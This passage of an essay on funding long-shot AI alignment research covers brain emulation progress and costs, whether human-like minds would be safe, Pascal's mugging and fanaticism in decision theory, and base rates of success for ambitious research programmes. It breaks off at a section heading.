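*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the original, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

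Building one takes three kinds of work:

1. **Recording.** Researchers measure the activity of neurons in living brains.
2. **Mapping.** They preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph each one. Software traces the neurons through the images, and people correct its mistakes, which is called proofreading. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
3. **Modelling.** They write equations for the neurons, use the recordings and the map to set the values in them, and connect the model to a simulated or robotic body.

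Mapping has come furthest. A 2024 connectome covers all of the roughly 140,000 neurons in an adult fruit fly's brain. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* adds a male fly's nerve cord. Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented that map in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*. According to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*, another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body, which earlier maps left out.

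Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), an American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

### From a wiring diagram to a working brain

A connectome isn't enough to emulate a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published its wiring in 1986, but no one has faithfully emulated it yet. The usual electron-microscope images show the shapes of neurons but little of their chemistry, which affects how strongly one neuron influences another. Recordings of neural activity could supply some of what is missing, but the best so far cover about half of the worm's neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm can't move.

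Learning is even harder. Connections between neurons change over hours and days, and an emulation needs the rules for those changes. To measure the rules directly, researchers would have to watch the same connections for days in an intact brain, but the imaging methods that are sharp enough destroy the tissue. Most models therefore leave learning out. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on emulation and AI strategy, such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories.

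The best-known recent demonstration has the same gap. In March 2026 Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that heads for food, stops to clean itself and then eats, and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more careful. The model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. The team chose by hand how the activity of a few neurons would affect the body, and separately trained controllers move the legs. Eon Systems accepts that the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough.

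Two weeks after the announcement, a team led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington made a virtual fly walk using the worm's connectome. The researchers connected the connectome to the fly's body and trained another network to turn the worm's motor signals into leg movements. Walking is therefore little evidence that a model reproduces a fly's brain. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, told The Transmitter that a random network connected in this way might also make the fly walk (*‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, 2026). Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that the company's fly is not a "full blown copy". Funders should ask how a random network performs on the same task.

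Size is a poor guide as well. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. But Schons points out that they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a cell. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that a Stanford project announced in November 2026 will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. The project relies on MRI and magnetoencephalography, which can't pick out single neurons across a brain. Even if the model predicted the scans perfectly, it would still be a simulation in Zanichelli and colleagues' sense.

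### What an emulation would cost

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent work on small animals. To map a human brain for $1 billion, researchers would need to cut that to about one cent, a further 10,000-fold reduction after a 165-fold reduction in roughly four decades.

Estimates of the cost and time needed to map a mouse brain have fallen quickly, though. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion and that a full map would take up to 17 years. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million, although later in the essay he puts the cost of the first map in the low hundreds of millions. The savings would come from AI that does most of the proofreading, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and a gel that swells the tissue so that the connections are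 visible under ordinary light microscopes.

Schons's estimates for complete emulations are optimistic by his own description, and they assume that someone first succeeds with a brain of under a million neurons:

| Emulation | Cost | Date | If things go worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | About $100 million | In 3 to 8 years | No estimate |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | 2030s | Ten times the cost, ten years later |
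| Human | Tens of billions of dollars | Late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later |

The human figure already assumes that methods will get cheaper. Schons calculates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, before anyone built a model from it. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts a human emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one emulation would take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour.

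### Would an emulated person have human values?

The safety argument for emulation is that a faithful copy of a kind, careful person would start with that person's values, so nobody would have to define human values or train them into a machine. Copies could then do alignment research, or developers could gradually make one more intelligent until it became a superintelligence. A less ambitious idea is to study the copy as a working example of human values.

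However, the first emulations probably won't be copies of specific people. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic human brain without any one person's memories and personality. People trust someone because of how that person has behaved over the years, and a composite has no such history.

A copy of a particular person could also go wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Lack of sleep, antidepressants and small genetic differences all affect how people learn or feel. According to the memo, if an emulation's learning rules were slightly off, the effect might be like taking a drug for years. The copy might pass every test in its first hour but become a different person by the end of the month.

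Whoever controls an emulation can also edit it deliberately. Making someone far more intelligent would be a much bigger change than any drug produces, and nobody knows which edits would leave a person's values unchanged. When Conjecture explained why its agenda was different, it said that people would trust an emulation because they trust the copying process, even though the emulation is still a black box.

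A copy's values can drift even if nobody modifies it. People change their minds over a lifetime, and an emulation could live much longer, in circumstances no human has faced. The argument is strongest for a faithful copy of a well-known person who works for a few hours and then stops, but a few hours of work by a few copies is unlikely to align a superintelligence.

Researchers can already learn about human values without an emulation, by interviewing living people or by studying language models, which have absorbed much of what people have written about right and wrong. Schons took up brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI. He has since become less certain that it would help, given how fast AI is developing, and now puts more weight on emulation's value to science and medicine.

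### Is a human-like mind safe enough?

Arb Research includes "Humanlike minds/goals are not necessarily safe" in its list of standard alignment problems. The best argument for human-like minds is that people have no experience with any other minds as capable. People know roughly how other people fail, and have laws and institutions to limit the damage. Byrnes adds that if humans can build a system that leads to a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs presumably can too. If humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds.

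This shows only that human-like AGIs could produce a good future. The evidence also comes from people who all think at about the same speed, depend on each other, and eventually die. An AGI might share none of these traits, and much of its usefulness would come from the differences.

Suppose, for example, that one person in 100 would abuse power if nobody could stop them. Among 1,000 different people in powerful positions, about ten would be abusers, and the other 990 could resist them. With 1,000 copies of one person, there is a 99% chance of no abusers and a 1% chance that all 1,000 are abusers. The expected number is ten in both cases, but if the copied person is an abuser, nobody is left to resist. Choosing the person carefully would help, though it is hard to test how someone would behave with that much power.

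The agendas also disagree about what makes human minds safe. Conjecture thinks engineers can mostly leave out emotions, values and desires, and relies on keeping the system's abilities within human limits. Byrnes thinks kindness comes from social drives. He also links the drive behind compassion to dehumanisation, and the one behind norm-following to status-seeking, so copying these drives would also copy some of the worst human behaviour. If he is right about kindness, a cognitive emulation would have little else to keep it safe once someone removed its limits.

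It is reasonable to expect a human-like system to be safe enough if it stays at human speed and ability, runs in small numbers and has people supervising it. There is little evidence that it would be safe outside those limits. Cognitive emulation tries to stay within them, so it has the best case on this condition. The other two agendas need human-like motives to stay good in a mind with far more power than any person has had, unless people use emulations only for modest tasks.

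| Agenda | Conditions of its own | Why the mind should be safe | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive emulation | Expert thinking breaks into understandable steps; the steps add up to a capable system; engineers can predict its limits; people keep the limits | Its abilities and failures stay within the range people are used to | It may lack human motives, so little protects people if the limits fail |
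| Brain-like AGI safety | Dangerous AI learns in a brain-like way; researchers find the drives behind kindness; the drives work in a machine | Similar drives make some people wise and kind | The drives may need human speed, a human society and a balance of power |
| Whole brain emulation | Affordable scanning; a model of how neurons respond and learn; a faithful copy of a particular person | It starts with the values of someone people trust | Copying errors, edits and long use could change those values |

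## Telling a long shot from a Pascalian wager

Each agenda in the last two sections needs several uncertain conditions to hold at once, so its chance of success may be very small. But if success might prevent human extinction, a supporter can defend almost any programme by saying that even a minute chance of preventing it is worth the money. This argument is sometimes sound reasoning about expected value and sometimes the reasoning behind Pascal's wager, which could justify nearly anything.

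### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence, because any chance of eternal happiness outweighs whatever they give up on Earth by believing. A common reply is that there are many possible gods, perhaps including one who lets only atheists into heaven. Every choice then has some chance of an infinite reward, so the prospect of one no longer favors belief.

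Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, made the problem harder by removing the infinity. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this arrow notation, even 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents more than seven trillion layers tall. The threat is absurdly unlikely, but adding an arrow makes the stakes vastly larger and the story hardly any more complicated, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks. Yudkowsky would not have paid, but he admitted he had no satisfactory theory of why not.

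Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned this into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money tomorrow. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back ten times the contents, but a much lower chance of getting back 2,000 times as much. The mugger then claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to use them to keep any promise, however generous. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day. Pascal hands it over because he expects, on average, to get 100 days in exchange for one.

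Pascal was safe as long as he trusted the mugger less when the promises grew. Once he settled on one probability for every promise, the mugger could choose a payoff large enough to make the bet look worthwhile. Someone pitching a research programme can do much the same by getting a funder to agree that the chance of success isn't zero, then describing how many people might live in the future.

### Fanaticism, and what it costs to reject it

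Fanaticism is the view that any chance of a gain, however tiny, beats a sure, modest gain if the possible gain is large enough. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) gives an exact version. For any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that a chance ε of V is better than v for certain. This holds even if v is a billion lives and ε is one in 10^100. Anyone who maximises expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to agree, because the gamble has the higher expected value whenever V is larger than v/ε.

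A funder can use hits-based reasoning without accepting Pascalian wagers. It can prefer a 10% chance of preventing 6,000 deaths to preventing 500 for certain, and still refuse to give up anything for a one in 10^100 chance, however large the payoff.

Wilkinson admits that fanaticism is counterintuitive but thinks that rejecting it is worse. The simplest reason is a chain of trades in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023). A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten times as many years but has a 0.1% lower chance of working, and then repeats the offer.

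| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks excellent, but someone who makes all of them will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond:

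- **Recklessness**, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. The person takes every trade.
- **Timidity.** At some point the person refuses a slightly lower chance of a prize, no matter how much larger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitivity.** The person holds that each ticket is better than the one before, but that the last is not better than the first.

Most people's instinct is to be timid, and the natural justification is that value has an upper limit. But if it does, the value of helping people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. If enough great things happened long ago in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty could add almost no value.

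Wilkinson gives a stranger example, in which someone rejects fanaticism and thinks a risky option is no better than a safe one. This person is also unsure how well life went in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. For some kinds of uncertainty, adding that unknown value to both options makes the risky one at least as likely to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some. It would then be very hard to deny that the risky option is better. Yet the person knows that if historians discovered exactly how well life went there, the risky option would again be no better, whatever they found.

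Recklessness has its own problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward for certain, which brings back Pascal's original wager. They don't endorse any of the three responses. Tarsney argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in their full generality. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel replies to Beckstead and Thomas that decision theory is a tool that fails when values are huge, and people can sometimes do without it.

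A funder doesn't have to resolve this paradox, because it arises only when prizes can grow without limit and probabilities are far below anything a person could estimate for a research project. If the funder decides in advance what success is worth, as in the earlier example, nobody can justify a hopeless programme by claiming a larger prize.

### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton revived it in 2019. According to Wilkinson, one of Monton's arguments is that people only live once. Maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble until the wins and losses average out, but nobody lives long enough to do that with gambles that have a one-in-a-trillion chance of winning.

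Wilkinson replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of many people, so their gambles can average out. This argument is stronger for malaria charities than for alignment, where there are few long shots and most could fail together.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that what the threshold excludes depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" might have a 50% chance, but each exact way those years could go has a minute chance, and a person who ignored them all would ignore the ten years too. They suggest disregarding only the extreme best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But if the threshold is 1 in 100,000, saving one life with a probability just above it is still at least as good as saving 10^80 lives with a probability just below it.

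Funders face a more practical problem. The invented programme from earlier costs $10 million and adds 0.15 percentage points to the chance of a success that comes in time and is adopted. If 10,000 donors gave $1,000 each, and each gift added an equal share, each donor would raise that chance by about 1 in 6.7 million. If they all ignored chances below one in a million, none of them would give, although a single funder with the same threshold would pay for the whole programme.

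People also tend to ignore chances that are easily large enough to matter. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss, and a 1% chance of success is respectable for a long-shot alignment project.

### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

Holden Karnofsky's answer to the mugger needs no threshold. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), five years before his essay on hits-based giving, he argued that a rough estimate of a huge benefit is weak evidence that the benefit is huge. Similarly, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate corrected for this by giving every beer the equivalent of ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with one five-star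 review then scored 3.78, and one with 100 five-star reviews scored 4.88.

The average plays the role of a prior, meaning what someone would expect before seeing the particular estimate. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the formula is:

> adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the prior's average and s is its standard deviation, which measures how widely the true values vary. The estimate is x, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The rougher the estimate, the closer the result is to m.

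For Pascal's mugging, GiveWell sets the prior mean m at 0 and the prior standard deviation s at 1. The mugger claims a value of X, but the claim is so rough that its error is also about X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 to about 0.001, so the larger promise has the lower adjusted value.

The invented programme cost $10 million and had estimated benefits of $28 million after subtracting harms, 2.8 times what the same money would have achieved in the funder's ordinary grants. To apply the formula, we can assume that proposals of this kind are on average as good as ordinary grants (m = 1), that s is also 1, and that e is 3 because the estimate multiplies several guesses together. The adjusted estimate is then (1 + 2.8/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = 1.18, which reduces the net value from $18 million to $1.8 million. If the average proposal is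 only 0.8 times as good as an ordinary grant, the net value falls to zero.

Better evidence would restore some of the value removed by the adjustment. Four independent estimates of 2.8 would halve the error to 1.5 and raise the adjusted figure to about 1.55, for a net value of about $5.5 million. Four estimates from people who had read the same forum posts would add much less, because they would not be independent.

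The philosopher Toby Ord objected in the comments that a normal distribution is the wrong prior for cases like the mugging. Such a prior is also a serious problem for hits-based reasoning, because it makes very large successes almost impossible. In the earlier table of ten invented grants, one grant prevented 4,800 deaths. A normal distribution with the same average and spread would produce a result that good about once in 740 grants instead of once in ten. A prior that allows for more hits shrinks a large estimate less. The formula shows how much the roughness of an estimate can matter, but its output depends on a prior that someone has to defend, preferably with evidence from past ambitious research.

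GiveWell also warns against multiplying an estimate by a conservative-looking figure such as 10%, because that figure isn't based on how rough the estimate is. A funder who has already lowered the chance of success because similar projects usually failed shouldn't shrink the final value again for the same reason.

### Checks for an alignment bet

The size of the probability is the obvious place to start. The table assumes that success is worth $20 billion and ignores partial payoffs and harms.

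| Added chance of a success that comes in time and is adopted | Worth to the funder | Prize needed to justify $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2 billion | $100 million |
| 1% | $200 million | $1 billion |
| 0.15% (the invented programme) | $30 million | $6.7 billion |
| One in a million | $20,000 | $10 trillion |
| One in a billion | $20 | $10 quadrillion |

If a programme has a 10% or 1% chance of success, a funder can argue about it as they would any risky investment. If the chance is one in a billion, the prize would have to be worth decades of world economic output to justify funding it. The estimate would also be meaningless in practice, because nobody has the evidence to tell one in a billion from one in a trillion.

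A funder should also find out where the probability came from. It might rest on a working prototype, a partial proof or the record of similar projects. Or someone might have picked a number that sounded modest, such as 0.1%, because the potential benefit was so large that even this would justify the funding. One way to check is to ask for the probability before anyone mentions the benefit. The chance that ten people can build an adequate model of protein binding in four years doesn't depend on how many lives it would save, so a supporter whose estimate changes with the size of the benefit isn't estimating whether the research will work.

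The funder can then test the estimate by cutting the value of success to a tenth, from $20 billion to $2 billion. The invented programme now has an expected loss of $9 million, and it only breaks even if success is worth $8 billion. The funder therefore needs good reasons for valuing success so highly. The programme still isn't Pascalian, because its probability of success comes from conditions that people can investigate.

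Passing this check proves little by itself. A tenth of 3^^^^3 is still an unimaginable number, so Yudkowsky's mugger would pass. The check can identify a project whose expected value barely justifies funding it, but funders can recognize a Pascalian wager only by examining the evidence behind the probability. A supporter who responds to bad news about the research by describing a bigger prize is doing what Bostrom's mugger did.

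### When one grant barely changes the odds

These checks do not settle whether a grant is a reasonable long shot or a Pascalian wager when the programme has a 10% chance of success but the grant raises that chance by only one in a million.

An entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, also called *Pascal's mugging*, compares work on existential risk to voting. Suppose that a vote has a 1 in 20 million chance of deciding an election, and that the better result is worth $500 to each of 100 million people. The vote is then worth $2,500 to the public, although it will almost certainly change nothing. Seat belts involve small chances too. If wearing one has a 1 in 5 million chance of saving the wearer's life on a given trip, over 30,000 trips the chance is about 1 in 170. (All these figures are assumptions.)

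A small alignment grant is more like voting than wearing a seat belt, because the donor won't repeat it 30,000 times. But voters know that officials will count the votes and someone will win, whereas an alignment agenda might fail however much anyone gives. Donors can divide among themselves only the chance of success that all their money adds, not the programme's full 10% chance, because some of that chance may exist without them.

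In the invented programme, a $1,000 gift's share of that added chance is worth $3,000, the same 3-to-1 ratio of value to cost as for the whole programme. The ratio stays the same even if the programme needs the full $10 million to achieve anything, provided each gift is equally likely to be the one that completes the budget. If the budget is already full, the gift may add nothing.

Many people still dislike the prospect of almost certainly achieving nothing. They think what matters is the difference they make themselves, and that they should avoid a large risk of making none. Hilary Greaves told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that people who feel this way shouldn't work on preventing extinction, because the chance that their contribution decides the outcome is tiny.

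However, Greaves does not recommend this attitude. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue that it conflicts with wanting the world to go well. In one of their examples, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will work. If both want to be sure of making a difference, they choose the safe projects and together save four lives but do some harm. If both had chosen the risky projects, they would have saved four lives and done no harm.

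Two funders would be in the same position if they could back rival alignment agendas and knew that exactly one would succeed. Real agendas can all fail, so no combination of them guarantees a success. But the example still shows why a funder shouldn't reject a grant only because it will probably make no difference. Greaves and colleagues add, citing Kosonen, that ignoring tiny probabilities of making a difference leads to very similar problems. *Better difference-making views* proposes versions of the attitude meant to avoid the problems, for example by no longer treating inaction as the default.

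Counting only the *added* chance, as the formula for one grant does, is consistent with these arguments. Greaves and colleagues accept that a person can maximise the expected difference they make, but object to an extra penalty for the risk of making no difference. They also leave open whether someone may reasonably want their own life to be meaningful. That is a fair concern for a researcher deciding whether to spend four years on a programme, but it is harder to justify for a foundation spending other people's money.

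A small probability can thus be respectable if it is one person's share of a larger group's real chance of success. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a stranger in a pub who asks for a pint and relies on realistic estimates of humanity's future instead of magic. A real danger is not enough to justify the request, because everyday actions might conceivably affect that future and the stranger can always claim some minute chance that the pint will save it. To show that a grant is different, its supporters should be able to say whom the money would hire, which condition for success that person would work on, and what the programme would drop without them.

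## Setting a starting probability from past ambitious research

Most estimates of whether a research programme will work come from people who already like it. A funder can get a less biased starting probability from the base rate, which is how often comparable past efforts succeeded, and then adjust it for the programme's details.

### Choosing a comparison class

Forecasters call the set of past efforts a comparison class, and the choice of class can change the estimate severalfold. Suppose an investor is considering a leukaemia drug that is about to enter its first human trials. According to In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, which uses data from 2014 to 2023, 6.7% of new drugs at this stage are eventually approved. The rate is 19.1% for drugs that treat blood disorders and 4.7% for cancer drugs. Leukaemia is a cancer of the blood, so the investor has to decide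 which rate to use.

An alignment agenda fits even more classes. ARC's search for heuristic explanations could count as work on an unproved conjecture, as a small research grant or as a moonshot. A few habits make the choice less arbitrary:

- Choose the class before looking up its success rate. Otherwise supporters and critics will each find one that suits them.
- Look for efforts that started from a similar point. A programme that already had a working prototype is a poor guide to one that has only a theory.
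- Decide what counts as success before counting.
- Only use records that include the failures.

A narrower class is usually more similar to the programme but has fewer members, and a class of one or two provides little evidence.

### Drugs, moonshots and conjectures

The table starts with the highest success rates. ARPA-E is the US government's agency for risky energy research, modelled on DARPA, the older military agency.

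| Efforts | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| ARPA-E awards | At least one scientific paper | 44% |
| Long-Term Future Fund grants | One reviewer's judgement | 30–40% |
| ARPA-E awards | At least one patent | 13% |
| Drug candidates, 2010s | Approval for sale | 9% |
| Drug programmes, 2014–2023 | Approval for sale | 6.7% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | Resolved within ten years | about 6% |
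| Projects at Alphabet's X | A "hit" | 2% |
| DARPA programmes, 2010–2014 | Passed on to users | no reliable figure |

Much of the variation comes from the definition of success. Publishing a paper is a much easier test than getting a drug approved.

Drug development has some of the best records, because a regulator either approves a drug or doesn't. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combines 25 publications on how often drug candidates that enter human trials fail to reach the market. On average, about 91% failed in the 2010s, compared with about 80% in the 1980s. Failure rates in individual datasets ranged from 69% to 98%. Even two sources covering roughly the same years, around the 1990s, gave 89% and 81%, or success rates of 11% and 19%.

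Several of these researchers belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and high failure rates help their case. However, In Vivo's success rate is even lower, perhaps partly because it counts each disease a company tests a drug on as a separate programme.

In Vivo attributes the differences in success rates between diseases partly to how well scientists understand the biology and whether they have a proven way to measure success in a trial. Alignment researchers lack both a good understanding of their problem and a proven measure of success, so the 4.7% for cancer drugs is probably a better guide than the 19.1% for blood disorders. Even 4.7% may be too high, since drugs have usually passed animal tests before human trials, and most long-shot agendas have nothing equivalent.

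The 2% figure comes from Astro Teller, who runs X, the moonshot company of Google's parent, Alphabet. X's hits include the driverless-car company Waymo, according to Malik's *CEO of Alphabet’s X, Astro Teller, on what makes a moonshot* (2025). X tries to "fail fast", so the ideas counted may include many that it dropped early and cheaply. If so, 2% is too low for an agenda that has already survived some scrutiny.

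Theory-heavy agendas may have more in common with mathematics. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, estimates how long conjectures listed on Wikipedia stay open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely. On such a curve, a conjecture that has been open for a century has the same chance of being settled in the next year as a new one, about 0.6%. That comes to 2.3% over four years and 5.8% over ten.

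These conjectures are famous, some because they are hard. People may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it. The list dates from 2014, with an update in 2020, and the rate has changed since then. In July 2026 an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026). The old figures are now probably too low for any agenda whose main obstacle is a well-defined mathematical problem.

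### Research agencies

DARPA has funded radical technology for decades, so it would be the natural comparison for a moonshot. But GAO, the US government's auditor, could not reliably work out how often results from 150 DARPA programmes reached military users. According to its *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015), DARPA defined and assessed these outcomes inconsistently. DARPA had successfully completed all 150 programmes, so even a reliable rate would have left out any that it cancelled.

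The Defense Department also runs programmes specifically to move new technology to users, and most of them track their results. But GAO found that most of these programmes choose fairly mature technologies, so a starting probability based on their results would be too high for a long shot.

ARPA-E has better data, but on papers and patents, which matter less. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) gives figures for both. ARPA-E did well compared with two other Department of Energy offices, although its awards were larger than those of one of them. The reviewers didn't expect any of its projects to have transformed the energy industry after only six years, and noted that some data-storage technologies took 40 years or more to become cheaper than printed paper. DARPA's director at the time had told them that there were "no viable metrics for judging success" at such an agency.

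By 2026 ARPA-E had given over $4.2 billion to more than 1,700 projects, which led to at least 173 new companies, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. That is about one company for every ten projects. The companies have raised $15.2 billion from private investors, but that doesn't show whether they have changed how people produce or use energy.

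The second National Academies review also compared companies that won awards with companies that were turned down. The winners had larger increases in patents and later funding (Lowry, 2026, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*). This kind of comparison helps a funder estimate how much an award adds to the chance of success, which a success rate alone doesn't measure. The reviewers also want ARPA-E to publish more about what it learned from projects that missed their milestones.

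### What funders know about their own grants

In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Peter Wildeford (then Peter Hurford) worried that a funder with poor selection would in effect be giving at random, and that the well-known hits might reflect survivorship bias. As one test of hits-based giving, he proposed adding up the good done by the biggest hits of the ten biggest foundations from 1975 to 2000, then dividing it by everything those foundations had spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash to poor people, he would be "pretty convinced".

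He offered $1,500 for an answer, later raised this to $2,000, and found a volunteer. In August 2017 he reported that the project wasn't feasible in that form. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and existing records typically started after 2000. Anyone who cites the record of hits-based philanthropy to justify a long shot is therefore doing so without a count of its results, because nobody has made one.

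The most comparable evidence from AI safety is a review of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds work on AI and other risks to humanity's future. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) searched online for the results of 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them. Eleven had gone as well as expected or better, and six had gone worse. Sempere found very little information about the other six, which had received 36% of the money.

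Sempere put the success rate at 30–40%, which he found intuitively disappointing, though he noted that it might be about right for a hits-based funder. Success here meant doing well against expectations, so the rate is far from a 30–40% chance of a breakthrough. One of the best results came from a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. The average audience for his videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether they had produced any researchers or donors.

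Coefficient Giving originally expected to publish an in-depth review of every grant. It moved away from this partly because, as Morgan Davis explained, a hits-based approach limits the benefits of holding each grantee to account. That makes sense for a single grant, but without the reviews, outsiders can't count how many grants were hits.

In *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, Prieto (2022) analysed 743 of the forecasts that the funder's staff had made about their grants and found that 51% had come true. Predictions made with over 90% confidence came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of them. Events that staff gave an average chance of 6% happened 12% of the time, so there is no sign that staff were too hopeful about unlikely events. However, most of the examples concern hiring, expansion and other near-term results, and the person who made a forecast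 usually scored it too.

### Three large programmes

Japan's government started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to overtake Western computing with machines that reasoned by logic. It spent about ¥54 billion over 11 years, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Engineers built five models of a parallel computer, one with 512 processors. But the industry had moved in another direction by 1992. According to the New York Times report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, the project missed many of its goals and produced technology that Japanese companies didn't want. The government offered the software free to anyone.

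The Human Brain Project is closer to alignment, because its original aim resembled whole brain emulation. Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within ten years. The EU and other funders promised €1 billion and provided €607 million, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. The project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole brain, as critics had predicted from the start. Upworthy Science's *How the Human Brain Project Built a Mind of its Own* covers both the aim and the result.

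The Human Genome Project succeeded. In 1990 an international group led by the United States set out to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years, for about $3 billion. The group finished in 2003, two years early and within budget, having read about 92% of the genome. Other researchers filled in most of the remaining gaps by 2022. Scientists already knew how to read DNA when the project began, so the main problem was doing it faster and more cheaply. Few long-shot alignment agendas start with a method that already works.

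### Why success rates look too high

People remember the Human Genome Project better than most failed programmes of its size. Suppose that 10 out of 100 ambitious programmes succeed, and that people remember nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. Someone who lists programmes from memory will count nine successes in 27, a rate of 33% instead of 10%. The success rate among everything that one agency funded in a given year is a safer starting point.

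Evaluators also change the goals afterwards. In June 1992, the same month as the critical newspaper story, Treleaven called the project a "major success" in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*. He accepted that some of its estimates had been too ambitious, but pointed to its influence on Japanese software research and on how governments organise joint research. He thought the most valuable part was putting together the plan. The Human Brain Project also got a positive evaluation. According to Helmholtz's *Successful Pioneering Work* (2024), an independent panel found that it had a lasting impact on brain research and praised the digital research platform it left behind.

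These may be real benefits, and a funder can count them as partial payoffs. But only one of the three programmes achieved its original goal, while all three count as successes if one favourable evaluation is enough. The definition of success therefore changes the base rate from one in three to three in three, which would lead to very different decisions.

A starting probability is harder to set for alignment because alignment has no clear test of success. The Human Genome Project could measure how much of the genome it had sequenced, but nobody can fully test a method for controlling AI more capable than people until such AI exists. A method that works on current models might fail on more capable ones. A team working on guaranteed safe AI might also build an excellent checker for power grids and call that a success, even though the funder had paid for a way to control powerful AI in general.

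The field's own record doesn't help much. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, gave up its main research push without finding a solution, and most other agendas are still running.

### From 2 successes in 20 to a 10% start

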